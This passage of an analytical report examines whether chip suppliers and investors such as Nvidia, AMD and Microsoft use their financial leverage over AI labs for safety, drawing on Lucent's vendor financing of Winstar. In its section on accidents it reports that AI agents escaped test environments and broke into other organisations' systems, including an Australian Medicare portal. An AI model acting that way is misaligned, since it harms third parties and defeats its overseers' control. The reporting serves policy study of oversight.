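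AMD has no stake in OpenAI that would lose value if it restricted OpenAI, and a restriction might even save AMD's shareholders money. If the final tranche were 25 million shares at $600 each, AMD would be giving OpenAI $15 billion of shares for completing its purchases. AMD would keep those shares if it refused to supply the last gigawatt, unless the contract protects OpenAI against a refusal. But AMD's share price would probably fall on the news, which could cost its shareholders more than they saved.

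Other parts of the deal make AMD less likely to restrict OpenAI. AMD's data-centre business had revenue of about $16.6 billion in 2025, and AMD expects each gigawatt to bring in more than $10 billion. OpenAI could therefore become a much larger part of AMD's business than of Nvidia's, and it could buy from Nvidia if AMD refused to sell. If OpenAI kept all 160 million AMD shares, it would also be one of AMD's largest shareholders and could vote against directors who wanted to restrict it.

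The AMD deal avoids the conflict of interest that comes from owning a customer, but AMD's dependence on OpenAI could make AMD just as lenient.

### Whether Nvidia invests to keep its customers

Nvidia may be investing in labs partly to keep them from switching to rival chips. If so, attaching safety conditions to its investments would work against that goal, because a lab that disliked the conditions would have one more reason to switch.

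Nvidia's quarterly report gives some support for this reading. According to the report, Nvidia invests to create opportunities for growth, develop the network of businesses around its products, and "strengthen our competitive position". Nvidia also obtained near-exclusive use of its equipment at the Ohio campus in return for its guarantee.

The timing of Nvidia's investment in Anthropic also suggests that Nvidia saw the deal as a way to win over a customer that relied mainly on its competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The following month, Nvidia announced its investment, along with a plan for the two companies to adapt their products to each other. Kress's statement on the earnings call that "for the first time, Anthropic is adopting NVIDIA" supports this interpretation, although it was an exaggeration because Anthropic already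 used some Nvidia GPUs.

Nvidia's investment did not keep OpenAI from making deals with other chip suppliers. OpenAI signed the agreement with AMD two weeks after Nvidia announced its $100 billion plan, and the one with Broadcom a week later. When OpenAI took Nvidia's money in February 2026, it also took money from Amazon and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Without Nvidia's money, OpenAI might have moved even more of its work to other chips, but nobody outside the two companies can tell.

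Nvidia says it invests in its customers because they lack credit. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* points to another motive. Nvidia relies on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back over time, so it has good reason to develop new customers by investing in them. In August 2026, Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion from outside the company for its customers' data centres. If the plan succeeds, more companies will be able to afford its chips, and losing any one of them will hurt Nvidia less.

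Keeping labs away from rival chips is therefore probably one of Nvidia's several motives, and a stronger one with Anthropic than with the neoclouds, most of which buy little besides Nvidia's equipment. This motive doesn't rule out safety conditions. Suppose Nvidia's chips and money are worth $5 billion more to a lab than the best alternative offer. The lab would accept conditions costing up to $5 billion before going elsewhere, so it would be unlikely to leave over a $50 million security audit.

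But Nvidia could use the same advantage to charge more for its chips or to demand a larger share of the lab's orders. Each dollar that a safety condition costs the lab is roughly a dollar that Nvidia could have taken for itself, so a supplier that wanted safer customers would have to give up some of that money. If AMD's offer were nearly as good as Nvidia's, Nvidia would have little extra money to give up and could impose only conditions that cost the lab little.

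The main reply is that labs can't easily leave their suppliers. Chips are scarce, with Nvidia's July report describing "certain supply constraints", and labs have signed contracts that last for years. A lab that needs every chip it can get would probably accept modest conditions from all of its suppliers. This argument is convincing while the shortage lasts, and it means Nvidia could ask for more than it publicly has so far.

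Long contracts help the supplier less than scarcity does, because they bind both sides. A lab that has committed to 20 years in an Nvidia-only building can't easily leave, but Nvidia can't add a safety condition halfway through without the lab's consent. A supplier's bargaining position is therefore strongest just before it signs, as with the Ohio guarantee.

Nvidia's release schedule gives it leverage over the labs almost every year. It began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in 2026 and plans to follow them with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and the labs will want each new system early. Nvidia could give a careless lab a later place in the queue. This would be easier than refusing to sell, since other customers would take the earlier places and the lab would still buy its chips eventually. Hyperscalers needed only about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, according to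 Kerravala, so even a three-month delay could give a lab's competitors a noticeable lead.

Nvidia could delay GPU deliveries most easily to xAI, which buys GPUs for its own data centres. To delay OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to hold up deliveries to their cloud providers as well, or persuade those providers to rent the first machines they receive to someone else.

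## What earlier vendor financing shows about leniency and pressure

Around 2000, makers of telecoms equipment had much the same power over their customers as Nvidia has over neoclouds today. New telephone and internet carriers needed the equipment, and many could buy it only with the seller's credit. Much of this lending ended in losses. One loan led to a long court case in which the judges described in detail how the supplier had used its power as a lender.

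### Lending to the carriers

Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, lent the most. Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001) put its promised loans and guarantees at $8.1 billion in September 2000, of which customers had used $2.0 billion. Six months earlier the total had been $7.2 billion, roughly 19 percent of a year's sales, according to *CFO* magazine.

eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that its Canadian competitor Nortel had promised customers $4.1 billion in financing at the end of 2000. That was about 15 percent of Nortel's 2000 revenue, which CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery* put at $28 billion. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was more cautious. It had lent about $340 million by May 2000, and in 2001 it offered customers $1.1 billion, mostly as leases.

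Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001 gives competition as the reason the company lent to its customers. A supplier that refused credit could lose the order to one that offered it.

Then many of the carriers ran out of money. Lucent (2002) deducted $4.0 billion from its profits over three fiscal years to cover loans and ordinary bills that customers might not pay. By September 2002 it expected to lose about $950 million of the $1.1 billion it still had on loan. At the end of 2002, Nortel had set aside $824 million against $1.12 billion of loans, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2003. The equipment was worth little once a carrier had failed. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to the carrier NETtel, and the highest bid for NETtel's assets after its bankruptcy was $21.4 million.

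*The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) describes Lucent as on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003. Bad loans contributed, but the collapse in sales and the cost of shrinking the company did much more damage. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad loans in fiscal 2001 and 2002, about 13 percent of the $26 billion it lost on its continuing business.

### Lucent and Winstar

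Winstar was an American carrier that connected office buildings to its network through rooftop antennas. It was an ordinary Lucent customer until October 1998, when Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line secured on virtually all of Winstar's assets. In return, Winstar had to buy 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay surcharges. Sloviter (2009) set out these terms in *In re: Winstar Communications*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit.

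Lucent was also supposed to build Winstar's network, but it lacked some of the skills, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do the work. Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent for the construction, and Lucent passed the payment on to the subsidiary. Lucent could not count this as revenue, but Winstar got cash and better-looking accounts.

In May 2000, Winstar repaid Lucent about $1.2 billion, partly with new bank loans. Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it opened another $2 billion line, of which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. Three of the conditions became important later:

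- Winstar could not spend more than $1.3 billion a year on equipment and other capital goods.
- If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could issue a refinancing notice, which would have revealed that Winstar was in serious trouble.
- If Winstar's banks lent it more money, Winstar had to use the increase to repay Lucent.

By the second half of 2000, Lucent was struggling to meet its revenue targets, and it used sales to Winstar to make up the shortfall. In *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.*, bankruptcy judge Rosenthal (2005) found that Winstar's purchases from Lucent were on average eight times as large in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Winstar paid for goods it didn't need, some of which never left Lucent's warehouse.

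In September 2000, Lucent proposed that Winstar buy $25 million of software. Within nine days the order had grown to $135 million, although less than $20 million of the software was of any value to Winstar. Lucent knew that Winstar's executives were saying they had no money, but it was refusing to pay about $65 million for construction work by a Winstar subsidiary, and it used that dispute to push Winstar into roughly $200 million of purchases before the quarter ended. Lucent also agreed to give Winstar credits that would arrive before the software payments were due, so it was funding its own sale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded about $1.1 billion of revenue in that fiscal year.

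The purchases took Winstar over its spending limit and pushed its debt to Lucent above $500 million. Lucent could issue the refinancing notice, but it waited while Winstar raised $200 million from Siemens, another equipment maker, and $270 million from private investors. Winstar asked to keep at least half of the Siemens money. Lucent threatened to stop lending, and on 7 December 2000 Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million.

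In March 2001, Lucent refused to pay the subsidiary's latest bill of about $62 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April.

When an American company goes bankrupt, the trustee who collects its assets can often take back payments the company made to creditors in the previous 90 days. This prevents some creditors from emptying the company before the others find out. For insiders, such as directors, the period is a year. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before filing for bankruptcy, so the trustee could recover the money only if Lucent was an insider.

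Lucent argued that a creditor became an insider only if it managed the debtor's daily business. The court required only that the two companies had a close relationship and did not deal at arm's length, meaning as independent companies each looking after its own interests. Sloviter accepted that a lender can press hard for repayment without becoming an insider, but Lucent had gone further by making Winstar buy things it did not need. Lucent's power came from its credit and its position as the main supplier, and the court did not base its finding on any shares in Winstar.

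Lucent had to return the $188.2 million and pay about $62 million for breaking the construction contract. The court also put Lucent's remaining claims, worth roughly $900 million, behind those of all other creditors. The ruling still creates a legal risk for suppliers that treat a borrower this way.

### What Lucent did with its power

Credit gave Lucent great power over Winstar, which Lucent used to raise its own sales. It could have used the same threats to make Winstar more careful. The contract already limited Winstar's spending to $1.3 billion, but Lucent pushed Winstar past that limit to get orders. A chip supplier with a safety covenant in its financing contract might likewise ignore it to make sales, which is an argument for having someone other than the seller enforce it.

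The delayed refinancing notice is an even closer parallel to a safety problem. Lucent knew something alarming about its customer that other investors did not, and it kept quiet because it expected their money to repay its loans. A chipmaker that learned of a serious security failure at a lab would have a similar reason to keep quiet if the lab was about to raise money.

Some people at Lucent clearly saw the danger. In the same month as the software deal, Lucent's chief executive, finance chief and treasurer met Bank of New York officials, partly in the hope of selling them Winstar's debt. Lucent was therefore trying to get rid of those loans while pressing Winstar to buy more on credit. A supplier's credit staff may understand a customer's problems and still not stop the sales staff from selling to that customer.

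Lucent was also lenient at times. From June 1999 it repeatedly threatened to stop paying for any of the subsidiary's work that it had not ordered in advance, but it kept paying, and had paid about $325 million by October 2000. Sloviter recounts that the bankruptcy judge thought there had been "too many 'one last times'" for the warnings to be effective. Lucent also financed more equipment from other manufacturers than it had to, and did not charge the penalties the contract allowed. Shortly before the bankruptcy, it gave Winstar several extra payment extensions, according to a Lucent spokesperson quoted by Tech Monitor.

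When Lucent finally carried out its threat to cut Winstar off, it avoided paying $62 million, but a month later Winstar was bankrupt and owed it hundreds of millions. Winstar was already insolvent and might have failed anyway. But a borrower that owes its supplier so much can reasonably doubt that the supplier will cut it off, and Lucent had given Winstar almost two years of evidence that it wouldn't.

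A lawsuit over a bankruptcy shows vendor financing at its worst, but Lucent did refuse some customers. It gave Jato, a small company that sold fast internet connections, a $50 million credit line to serve 14 local markets. When Jato decided to expand to 50, Lucent would not lend more unless Jato first raised money from shareholders, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. Other investors put in more money and Jato expanded, but it later ran out of cash and closed.

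Of these telecoms cases, Jato's comes closest to a supplier restraining a customer, but Lucent was protecting its loan, not the public. Lucent's refusal also didn't stop the expansion, because Jato found money elsewhere. A lab with other investors could do the same if a supplier refused to finance it on safety grounds.

### Research on suppliers as lenders and part-owners

Trade credit is the extra time to pay that suppliers commonly give their customers. In *Trade Credit* (1997), Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan asked why suppliers lend to businesses that banks turn away. They used a survey of more than 3,000 small American firms from the late 1980s, which recorded how much each firm owed its suppliers, how much its customers owed it, and how it dealt with banks.

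Firms that had less access to bank credit relied more on their suppliers for credit. Petersen and Rajan suggested that suppliers have three advantages over banks: they learn about a customer's business through its orders, they can resell the goods if the customer fails, and they can stop deliveries if the customer behaves badly. They noted that a threat to stop deliveries is more believable when the customer accounts for only a small share of the supplier's sales.

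They also argued that a supplier has an implicit equity stake in its customer, even if it owns no shares, because it expects to profit from future sales and loses those profits if the customer fails. Firms with higher profit margins gave their customers more credit, which fits this idea. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a high-margin firm has more to gain from any extra sale and so is more willing to finance one.

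Nvidia's implicit stake in OpenAI may be as important as its shares. If OpenAI's growth in 2025 brought Nvidia $33 billion to $39 billion of sales, as estimated earlier, Nvidia earned about $25 billion to $29 billion of gross profit on them at a 75 percent margin. That one year's profit is almost as much as the $30 billion Nvidia later invested in OpenAI. Nvidia would therefore still have a reason to keep OpenAI in business if it sold its shares, at least if it could not easily sell the same chips to someone else.

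Benjamin Wilner's *The Exploitation of Relationships in Financial Distress* (2000) models the effect of such a stake when a customer can't pay, comparing an ordinary lender with a supplier that earns much of its profit from the borrower. Suppose a bank and a supplier have each lent a struggling company $100 million, and each would recover $60 million by forcing it to close. The bank will accept any settlement worth more than $60 million. The supplier expects another $25 million of profit from future sales if the company survives, so it will accept anything above $35 million.

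The company can therefore get up to $25 million more in concessions from the supplier than from the bank. In Wilner's model, suppliers anticipate this and charge more interest at the start. Companies that are more likely to get into financial trouble still prefer to borrow from a dependent supplier, because they expect gentler treatment later.

This result is theoretical, so it shows what would follow from Wilner's assumptions and not how often suppliers give way. Some data fit the model. Vicente Cuñat (2007), in *Trade Credit: Suppliers as Debt Collectors and Insurance Providers*, found in the accounts of British companies that they received more credit from their suppliers when they were temporarily short of cash. Lucent's repeated extensions to Winstar also fit. But all of this evidence concerns late payments. A supplier that forgives a debt to keep a customer would probably overlook careless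 conduct for the same reason, but neither Wilner nor Cuñat tested that.

The most relevant study of shareholdings is *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships* (2006), by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Shawn Thomas. They examined more than 10,000 relationships between American suppliers and their major customers, and found that only a small minority of the customers owned shares in the supplier.

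Customers were more likely to hold a stake in a supplier when the supplier had trouble raising money elsewhere or when a complete contract was hard to write, for example because the two companies were developing something new together. Relationships with a stake lasted significantly longer than those without one. Fee and colleagues concluded that ownership helps bind trading partners together, though companies may also invest in partners they already expect to keep.

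In this study the customer owned part of the supplier, which resembles OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares more than Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. The reasons for investing carry over fairly well, since Nvidia and the labs adapt their products to each other and neoclouds have trouble raising money. The finding on how long relationships last is harder to apply, because it reflects a customer's reason to keep buying rather than a supplier's reason to keep selling. If stakes do prolong both kinds of relationship, a supplier that owns part of a customer should be slower to cut it off, even when it has a good reason to.

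### How Nvidia differs from Lucent

Nvidia can pay for its investments far more easily than Lucent could. Lucent's gross margin, historically at least 40 percent, fell to about 10 percent in fiscal 2001. Its credit rating dropped below investment grade, and its lenders required it to meet minimum earnings every quarter. Nvidia earned about $87 billion of gross profit in the quarter to October 2026, more than the $58.1 billion it had invested in shares over nine months. In Nvidia's case, much of the borrowing is by customers such as Nscale.

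Lucent put the most pressure on Winstar when Lucent itself was desperate for revenue. Nvidia isn't in that position while chips are scarce. But in a slump it would have to find buyers for the parts it has already ordered, most obviously among neoclouds that depended on its money.

Nvidia's financing is large relative to its revenue, however. As of October, its guarantees could have required it to pay up to $118 billion, about a third of its sales over the previous four quarters. Lucent's promised loans and guarantees were roughly 19 percent of a year's sales, and Nortel's were about 15 percent. The comparison overstates Nvidia's current exposure because most of the $118 billion is for the Ohio campus, where the guarantees have not yet taken effect. Nvidia has already paid for its shares, so a fall in their value would not force it to find new cash. But guarantees on this scale give Nvidia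 a much larger interest in one customer's survival than Lucent had in the survival of most of its borrowers.

Nvidia's customers also appear to be using the equipment. Its commitments to rent spare capacity from cloud companies fell between July and October, which suggests that other customers were taking that capacity. Many telecom carriers, by contrast, had built networks with few users. Winstar bought about $244 million of Lucent equipment that eventually sold for a small fraction of that amount.

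That is reassuring for Nvidia's shareholders but makes the comparison more worrying for safety. Winstar's unneeded software sat unused, and buying it mainly hurt Winstar's investors and creditors. A lab that takes more chips than it planned will probably use them to train larger models or serve more users, whether or not its safety work has kept up. Pressure to buy chips can therefore increase the danger to the public even when every purchase makes commercial sense.

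Lucent benefited quickly from its demands, since each order raised the revenue it reported at the end of the quarter. A supplier that insisted on longer safety testing would get no such reward and might sell fewer chips. The Winstar case is good evidence that a supplier will use its credit to get something it wants, but it doesn't show that a supplier will want safety.

Nvidia also has more power over customers that depend more on its money. Winstar needed Lucent's cash every quarter and was much smaller than Lucent. Nscale, which relies on Nvidia for most of its latest financing, is in a similar position, and Nvidia could probably push it to buy more chips, much as Lucent pushed Winstar. OpenAI has several other large investors and chip suppliers, so it could resist pressure that a neocloud like Nscale would have to accept.

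## What supplier-investors have done when safety was in question

Lucent used its power over a customer to raise its own sales. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have similar power over AI labs, and several disputes and accidents since 2023 have given them chances to use it for safety reasons.

### What would count as acting

When a lab's safety is in doubt, a supplier-investor can respond in four ways:

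- It restricts the lab if it refuses, delays or attaches conditions to chips, computing capacity or money because of how the lab behaves.
- It presses the lab if it asks for a particular change, such as an outside audit, but keeps supplying it.
- It protects the lab if it helps the lab or its managers escape a restriction that a board or a government has imposed.
- It does nothing and carries on selling.

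In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider because OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was prepared to build. OpenAI got the rest from Oracle and others. Microsoft had turned down business from a lab it partly owned, but its reasons were capacity and cost, not safety.

Private pressure may leave no public trace, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that suppliers haven't applied any. Dimson and colleagues could measure how often engagement worked only because an investor gave them access to its files. A lab that delays a model at an investor's request will probably announce the delay as its own decision. A large cut in supply is much harder to hide, because the lab's users would notice the missing capacity and a listed supplier might have to tell its shareholders. The lack of any known cut is therefore fairly good evidence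 that no supplier has made a large one.

### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied nearly all of its computing, but it had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission and no comparable duty to investors.

- On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.
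- Over the weekend, investors and OpenAI executives pressed the directors to take Altman back, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined the talks. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- A few hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
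- On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join that group unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.
- Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to Altman's return. Only one of the four who had voted against him stayed on the board.

Microsoft's offer gave those threatening to resign a workable way to rebuild the company elsewhere. AI researchers who quit normally lose the models they were working on and the computing to build new ones. Microsoft could supply both, since it owned the data centres and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week, "We are below them, above them, around them."

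Microsoft could also have used its supply of computing as leverage. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing credit. According to Forbes, some investors hoped Microsoft would withhold that credit to force the directors to give way. Microsoft isn't known to have threatened this, but it is still the clearest known case of investors considering a cut in a lab's computing as a way to control it. They wanted to reverse a decision made by the board that was supposed to keep OpenAI to its mission.

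The employees might have won without Microsoft. Most of them supported Altman, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without him. A company also didn't need shares in OpenAI to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But Salesforce couldn't offer the same computing power or the kind of licence to OpenAI's models that Microsoft had obtained as part of its investment.

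People close to the events disagree about whether the directors acted on safety grounds. Three days after the dismissal, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust in March 2024 and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

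The two accounts are compatible, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous, and they still need that trust to oversee safety. Nadella made his offer before the directors had given Microsoft detailed reasons for their decision. Accepting the offer would have moved OpenAI's researchers to an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it. Microsoft was protecting its investment and the products it had built on OpenAI's models, but this also protected Altman from the only people with formal authority to restrain him.

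Microsoft, as a supplier-investor, shared safety oversight with OpenAI through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major new models before release. In 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

### What Nvidia has asked of its customers

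The best-known disagreement between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an AI lab was about safety, and Nvidia later agreed to invest in that lab. In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this, and Amodei later called the accusation an outrageous lie. Five months after Huang's remarks, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang called the partnership "a dream come true".

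Neither man seems to have asked the other to change his mind as a condition of the deal. In January 2026, while Nvidia was lobbying to sell advanced chips to China, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so Nvidia's investment plainly hadn't stopped him from criticizing its position. Nvidia hadn't used the investment to ask for more caution either, at least in public. The companies' announcement covered computing capacity and joint engineering work and included no safety conditions.

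Nvidia's other announcements are similar. The September 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI tied the investment to gigawatts of installed equipment. Axios reported that under the July 2026 agreement with Safe Superintelligence, the lab would be able to increase its computing tenfold and would help Nvidia develop its current and future products. The published benefits to Nvidia concern its hardware, even though a lab founded to build safe AI is where a chipmaker would be most likely to take an interest in safety research. The full contracts are private and could contain other terms.

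Nvidia has also argued against letting anyone switch off chips after they are sold. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* in August 2025. Some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location at the time, and Chinese officials had just questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls. *No Backdoors* argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This is a serious objection, since someone who stole control of the switch could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI labs.

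Without an off switch, a supplier that discovers a lab is running a dangerous project can withhold new chips, repairs and software updates, but it can't stop the chips the lab already has. Nvidia later developed software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location, but customers choose whether to install it, and a lab hiding a dangerous project presumably wouldn't.

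Nvidia is less opposed to controlling its customers when the controls suit its business. Since late 2017, the licence for its GeForce gaming card drivers has barred most use of the drivers in data centres, where Nvidia sells more expensive chips. In 2021, during a shortage, it released a gaming card with software that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia wanted those cards to go to gamers, and it offered miners a separate product. But it soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and outside programmers later found their own ways around it.

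A speed limit that buyers know about in advance is different from a remote off switch, so Nvidia hasn't contradicted itself, but it has been willing to restrict how people use its chips. It has also put a safety condition in the licence for its own open AI models, which earn it little directly. In 2025, users automatically lost their rights under that licence if they disabled a model's safety guardrails without putting comparable ones in place. Nvidia has announced nothing similar for the labs that buy its chips, though those labs can do far more harm.

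### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

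Taken literally, this would have forced Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and could have cut off nearly all of Anthropic's computing. The formal notice a few days later covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts. All four had agreed to invest in Anthropic by then, but they responded in different ways.

| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Public response |
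| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Kept offering Claude outside defence work and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic |
| Amazon | $8 billion by the end of 2024 | Kept offering Claude outside defence work |
| Google | About 14 percent of the company in early 2025 | Kept offering Claude outside defence work |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Huang hoped for a settlement but said that failure was "not the end of the world" |

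Three of the suppliers helped protect Anthropic from a restriction. In this case that favoured safety, because the government was punishing the lab for limits it had set on dangerous uses. Microsoft's brief also supported the principles behind those limits. But all three suppliers resold Claude, so a broad ban would have hurt their sales. They would have had the same commercial reason to resist if the government had acted because Anthropic was careless.

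Financial interest alone doesn't explain the differences. Microsoft had agreed to invest less than Amazon or Nvidia, yet it did the most. It had built Claude into its office software, and as a large defence contractor it had to find out quickly what the designation would forbid. Nvidia had promised twice as much as Microsoft, but it could expect to sell its chips to other labs if Anthropic shrank.

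Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the conflict, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Such private contact rarely becomes public. Neither man disclosed what Jassy wanted. He could have encouraged Anthropic to stand firm or urged it to compromise on its two exceptions, and outsiders would have been unable to tell which.

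### Accidents, and an argument about speed

Nvidia partly owns OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and each of them had a serious safety failure in 2026 or just before it. Around the new year, users of xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, which led to investigations in several countries. On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia, and thanked Nvidia for helping it expand its computing capacity. Nvidia had probably agreed to invest before the scandal began, so the announcement is weak evidence that Nvidia didn't care about the scandal, but better evidence that the scandal didn't stop the funding.

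Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In a similar failure with wider political consequences, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of it only in September. Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct effects minor.

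Nvidia signed its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus in August, after the breach but before its disclosure, so it may not have known about the breach. OpenAI's computing supply doesn't appear to have suffered afterwards, since the company released another leading model in November. Its cloud providers arguably had grounds to intervene. Microsoft's and Amazon's standard terms forbid customers to use their services to break into other people's systems, and customers who do so can be suspended. OpenAI could reply that it never intended the intrusion, and its own contracts may be more forgiving than the standard ones. Suspending OpenAI would have cut off the many people and businesses that use its products, so a demand for better containment of test agents would have been more proportionate. No supplier made such a demand publicly, though one may have done so privately.

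These incidents contributed to an open argument about how fast the labs should go. On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei called for a more measured pace of development. *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google expressed sympathy with his concerns.

Huang and Amodei spoke one after the other at a Salesforce conference three days later. Amodei compared AI risks to faulty car brakes. He said a manufacturer should first check its own practices, and then the industry should agree on standards and governments should cooperate. Huang answered that safety was the top priority but an engineering problem, which companies could solve with enough testing and without slowing down. He said a company that couldn't show its product was safe should not release it, and that no new laws were necessary.

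Huang's position hardened over the summer. In August, he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that he also called AI leaders "irresponsible" for frightening the public and suspected them of ulterior motives.

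A supplier that sees hardly any chance of an accident has little reason to restrict anyone. But Huang gave zero as the chance of the world ending, and a lesser disaster could still do Nvidia serious harm. His advice not to release unproven products is a kind of safety standard, and Nvidia could have put it into its contracts.

Nvidia was also unusually well placed to help labs that wanted to slow down together. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Each lab fears losing ground to the others. Nvidia supplies all of them, directly or through cloud companies, so it could in principle have offered to slow deliveries to every lab at once. Such an offer would have raised questions under competition law and reduced Nvidia's sales. Huang instead argued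 publicly against slowing down.

Huang had some reason to be suspicious, since a leading lab can benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, and the labs kept ordering chips while their leaders talked about caution. But his own motive is at least as open to question, because few companies had more to lose from a slowdown than Nvidia.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (checks on whether a model behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI made the decision itself, and no supplier is known to have asked for it. Nvidia, as OpenAI's guarantor, and Microsoft, as one of its largest owners, both had a reason to want the model's revenue. If either pushed for a release, it did not succeed. However, a delay of a few weeks would have cost them little, so the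 decision is only weak evidence of OpenAI's independence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after that report, the leaders of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The label is the administration's new term for AI in general. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of oversight, which Mascellino lists:

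1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the other three.

The signatories later agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord carries no penalties. *Trump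 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord's published commitments make each signatory responsible for its own models, not for its customers' conduct. Nvidia develops AI models as well as chips, so it has to form a team and hire an auditor for those models. But it doesn't have to ask whether a customer has done the same, and it has no right to read the auditor's report on OpenAI or Anthropic. The commitments also allow it to sell chips to a lab that has broken them.

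The accord gives Nvidia some say over how its customers should behave, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the signing, and Semafor reported that he gathered support for it. This is the closest Nvidia has come to publicly pressing labs on safety. The pressure is weak, though, because the labs agreed to the same text voluntarily and some of the measures resemble what they already did. The accord also has no penalties, which suited Huang's preference for self-regulation over new laws.

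Ownership doesn't explain who signed. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all own parts of AI labs, but of the four, only Nvidia and Google signed. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did attend the lunch where the executives agreed on the text.

### Suppliers without a stake

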